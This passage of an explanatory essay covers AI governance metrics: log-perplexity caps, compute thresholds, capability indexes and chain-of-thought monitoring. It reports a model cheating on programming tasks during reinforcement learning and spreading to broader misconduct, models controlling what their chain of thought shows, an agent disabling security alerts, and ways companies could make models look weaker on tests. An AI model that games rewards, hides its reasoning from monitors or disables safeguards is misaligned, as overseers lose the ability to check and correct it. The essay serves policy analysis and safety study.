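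Other researchers soon found that bad medical advice had a similar effect, even on very small models. OpenAI researchers reported that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. Later in 2025, Anthropic found that misconduct could spread without anyone choosing harmful examples. When one of its models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, the model's scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply. *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, a commentary on the study, argues that this is unsurprising because models learn from human behaviour, and a person who gets away with one shortcut tends to look for others. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but its misconduct spread much less to other situations.

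These results modestly support the orthogonality thesis. A few hundred or a few thousand examples changed how a model treated people without making it much more or less capable. But the results don't show that the model acquired a stable goal. GPT-4o still answered harmlessly about four times in five, which is hard to reconcile with a single-minded plan to harm humanity.

The results also suggest that developers can't choose a model's aims one at a time. Training that rewards one kind of deceit may encourage others, so tolerating a small dishonesty in programming can affect how a model advises a patient. Training in good conduct in one area may also improve conduct in others. This is closer to Armstrong's suggestion than to the view that every combination of goals is equally easy to produce.

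## Can one measure show how dangerous an AI system is?

Because a system's aims are hard to test, some developers want to limit something easier to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on a model's error in predicting text, known as log-perplexity. Under his proposal, no company would go past a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in an OpenAI statement, though they wanted to use it alongside other evaluations.

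### Prediction and compression

To calculate log-perplexity, testers take text that the model hasn't seen and look up the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually followed. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The four terms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0.

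The same probabilities determine how far the text can be compressed. Suppose someone wants to send it as a string of 0s and 1s to a friend who has a copy of the model. A token with a probability of one half can have a one-digit code, because there are two such codes, and a token with a probability of a quarter can have a two-digit code, because there are four. The friend can decode the text because the copy makes the same predictions. The text takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 digits, or 1.5 per token, and multiplying 1.5 by ln 2 gives the 1.04 above.

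A token with probability p needs about −log₂ p binary digits, so a better predictor is a better compressor. The reverse also holds, because a compression scheme that gives a token a three-digit code in effect treats its probability as one in eight.

Compressing something means finding patterns in it, which is why many researchers connect compression with intelligence. To compress a page of solved multiplication problems, a program that uses only the frequency of each digit needs several bits for every answer, but one that can multiply needs almost none. Text written by people covers nearly everything people think about, so almost any knowledge or skill should help to predict, and so compress, some of it.

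But a model can also improve its predictions with knowledge that nobody would call intelligence, such as how a particular programmer likes to name files. The score counts every token equally, whether it is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. People write many false things, and a model that predicts text well will predict them too.

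### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on part of its own code. The third column below converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
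| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

From the first ChatGPT to groundbreaking mathematics, the measure rose only from 37 to 47 percent. Nobody could have predicted the models' abilities from those numbers, as Pachocki himself says. He expects new abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 range but doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would therefore rest on a guess that whatever abilities appear below it could be dangerous.

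Companies may not have long to decide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the sudden change may be an artefact of how OpenAI measures log-perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tests on a small amount of text.

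Pachocki lists several weaknesses of his measure, including that different companies' figures aren't comparable. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a figure of 0.237 on Anthropic's text, while GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's. This doesn't mean that Fable predicts better, because some text is easier to predict and companies cut text into tokens differently. If another company cut the four-token text above into eight tokens, and its model's predictions still compressed the whole text to 6 digits, the model's log-perplexity would be half as large.

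Companies can solve this problem if they cooperate. Microsoft, which had access to OpenAI's test text and cuts text in the same way, reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 model. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies may in future need to measure the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they cut it.

Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because even a perfect model couldn't predict all of a text. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 percent of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only 15 percent if it is 0.3. Lewis compares log-perplexity to reaction time, which has exact units but doesn't measure ability in equal steps.

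### Kaplan's reply

Pachocki also concedes that log-perplexity does not reflect what happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan made this his first objection when he replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls pretraining loss, the usual name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, gives the figures.

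| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well. The later two are much more capable mainly because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. The same pattern appears in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

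Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers in this period largely stopped scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning, which greatly improved the models' reasoning. Anyone watching only the loss would have missed most of this progress.

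Anthropic's figures for 2026 give Pachocki more support. They include losses and index scores for seven Claude models from Fable 5 onwards, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. That may be partly because newer models are better at everything, but it suggests that loss is a fair guide to the order of models that one company trains in similar ways. Loss fails as a guide when the training method changes, and a limit on loss would give companies a reason to change their methods.

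The need to monitor models is another argument for Pachocki's proposal, and the table doesn't address it. Developers often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Better pretraining lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning. In their statement, Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. If unwritten reasoning is the main worry, it makes more sense to limit pretraining, which strengthens that reasoning, even if the limit doesn't catch a model like o3.

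Kaplan accepts that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. He replies that the models developers use as monitors will improve too. He has not shown that this will be enough, since even a better monitor cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down.

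### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them to control something. His example was the money supply, but the rule, now known as Goodhart's law, applies much more widely. If a hospital has to see every patient within four hours, it may start to count a nurse's greeting as being seen. Waiting times then stop being a good sign of how well the hospital works, because its managers have a reason to improve the figure without improving anything else.

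Companies now compete to lower their models' loss, but if there were a limit on how low it could go, they would want it to look high. The crudest method, described in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), is to build a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its average loss is infinite, even though it may be very capable.

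An auditor would notice that, but a company could be subtler. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer makes it assign a probability of one in a million to one in every hundred correct tokens. Each of those tokens adds 13.8 to the sum, which raises the average to 0.83 and makes the model look weaker than the one that produced the mathematics.

Kaplan mentions less obvious ways to make a model's loss look worse, such as changing how training ends, adding a second training objective, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it look worse. To look worse on an index of finished abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and he thinks auditors could detect a lie more easily.

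Some changes wouldn't clearly be cheating. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and the model's ordinary loss might rise as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. They could take a smaller model that stays within the limit and train it much harder on tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks, and a mistake in how one awards points can encourage reward hacking. Kaplan cites Claude's falling misalignment scores as evidence that larger pretrained models are safer, but calls this evidence preliminary. The evidence that badly designed rewards are dangerous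 is stronger, since Anthropic has seen cheating on programming tasks spread to other misconduct.

### Several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other things to track:

- an index of general ability after all training, such as the ECI;
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still do.

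He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with employee-like access, to test models before release. Under his proposal, a company would wait some days after training a new model before using it to develop its successors. OpenAI already publishes figures of the third kind, including its agents' success rates on research tasks.

Several measures are harder to game than one, but someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145. GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. A rule that stops models crossing either limit would stop both of them, while a rule that stops only models crossing both limits would stop neither. Companies would have good commercial reasons to argue for the second rule.

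Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks that the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. He also cites Kaplan's point that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues extend this worry: if companies keep discovering better methods that they can't use, a thief or a company that breaks the agreement could use the accumulated methods to advance very quickly. They still favour the limit because the delay has value in itself and nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem.

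### Limits on computing power

Governments have so far preferred to measure the computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, to define a "frontier model", and counts later training as well. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

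A common rule of thumb is to estimate the operations in pretraining as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. A developer can make this estimate before training begins, while plans are still easy to change.

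Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. Still, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, meant to pick out the most advanced models, evidently misses some of them.

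The reason is that training methods have improved so fast. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single model, though it would still need a great deal of computing for experiments. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations. That would help for a while, but if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, they would cancel out the tenfold reduction in about two years.

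This matters more for treaties than for domestic law. A law can combine the threshold with other criteria, as the AI Act does by letting the European Commission designate models below it. backslashN worries about international plans that depend on inspectors being able to watch every computing centre large enough to train a dangerous model. If smaller centres are enough, inspectors will have many more to find.

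### What makes a system dangerous

Computing, loss and index scores all concern ability or what produces it, but danger also depends on motive and access. The swindler could take the retired teacher's savings because she wanted the money, knew how to win the teacher's trust, and eventually got access to the account. An honest accountant, or an equally dishonest swindler in prison without a telephone, might have the same IQ without posing the same danger.

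Safety frameworks at AI companies often concentrate on particular skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks that specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can test for this by having novices simulate the important steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds. The result is far more informative about that danger than any general score could be. But such tests take time and can find only dangers that somebody has thought of.

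In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, because that is what matters for AI's effects. They say people can limit a system's power even as its abilities grow, using familiar methods from other fields such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and building in ways to shut it down.

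The OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts after misreading an instruction shows why it is attractive to include access in a measure of danger. The agent could do this without great intelligence because it had permission to change the settings. With less access, the same misunderstanding would have been harmless.

Ability and power are harder to separate in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. An able system may get power that nobody meant to give it, by finding a flaw in the software or persuading an employee. Companies also want to give capable systems more access, because an assistant that has to ask permission for everything saves little work. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is good as long as systems can't get round the restrictions, but it is unclear how long that will last. A measure of general ability could help give the people who set access rules some warning before the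 rules stop working.

People's answers to this question depend partly on how they view intelligence. Realists, who think that intelligence is one universal process, tend to expect one main threat, a system so intelligent that nobody can control it. They would find a single scale of how close we are to such a system extremely useful, even if rough. Pluralists, who think there are many different kinds of intelligence, expect many different dangers and see little reason why one number should track them all.

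A case from 2022 supports the pluralists. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company had a program that designed molecules and normally penalised toxic ones. As an experiment, they reversed the penalty, and in less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be dangerously toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the new molecules, and turning a formula into a weapon would take much more work. But the program couldn't hold a conversation, and no index of general ability would have identified it as especially dangerous.

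The realists can answer that such tools do only what someone uses them for, whereas a very capable general system might act against everyone's wishes in ways that no list of dangers includes. Both kinds of danger can exist, but a limit on general ability addresses only the one the realists describe. Reducing the danger from the molecule program requires rules about who can buy the chemicals.

### Why a simple measure might still be worth having

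A police officer at the roadside can't measure how dangerous a driver is, because that depends on the driver's skill, tiredness and temper, and on the state of the brakes. The officer can measure the alcohol on the driver's breath, and most countries set a legal limit for it, even though some people drive worse sober than others do after two glasses of wine. The limit works because legislators can agree on a number in advance, an officer can check it in minutes, and a driver who is over it has few grounds to dispute the result.

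The alternative is to judge each system's risk as a whole. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project says this would be ideal if governments did it well, because companies would then gain by choosing safer methods, even less efficient ones. But judgements of risk are subjective, and an incompetent or malicious government could more easily misuse them. A company that wanted to continue could also find an expert to say its system was safe.

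Breath tests also have the advantage that the usual way to get a lower reading is to drink less. The measures proposed for AI differ a good deal in this respect.

| Measure | When the developer knows it | How a company could get under a limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | before training | find more efficient methods | better methods |
| Pretraining loss | before reinforcement learning | make predictions look worse | later training |
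| General index | after training | hold back abilities in the tests | aims and access |
| Tests of particular skills | after training and weeks of work | hold back those skills | dangers nobody has thought of |

Pretraining loss is available early and comes closer to measuring ability than the amount of computing does, but it is the easiest to falsify. That seems the most serious objection to Pachocki's proposal. The mismatch with o3 shows that a loss limit needs a second limit, but a limit on a number that companies can change at will wouldn't restrict them at all. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors would catch the worst cases and could tighten the rules over time. That is plausible if the auditors can see the code, but a measure that depends on inspecting code is less simple than it looked.

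It would also need a limit. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki has set neither a first value nor a date, and Larsen and colleagues point out that he hasn't said who would decide whether a company had exceeded the limit.
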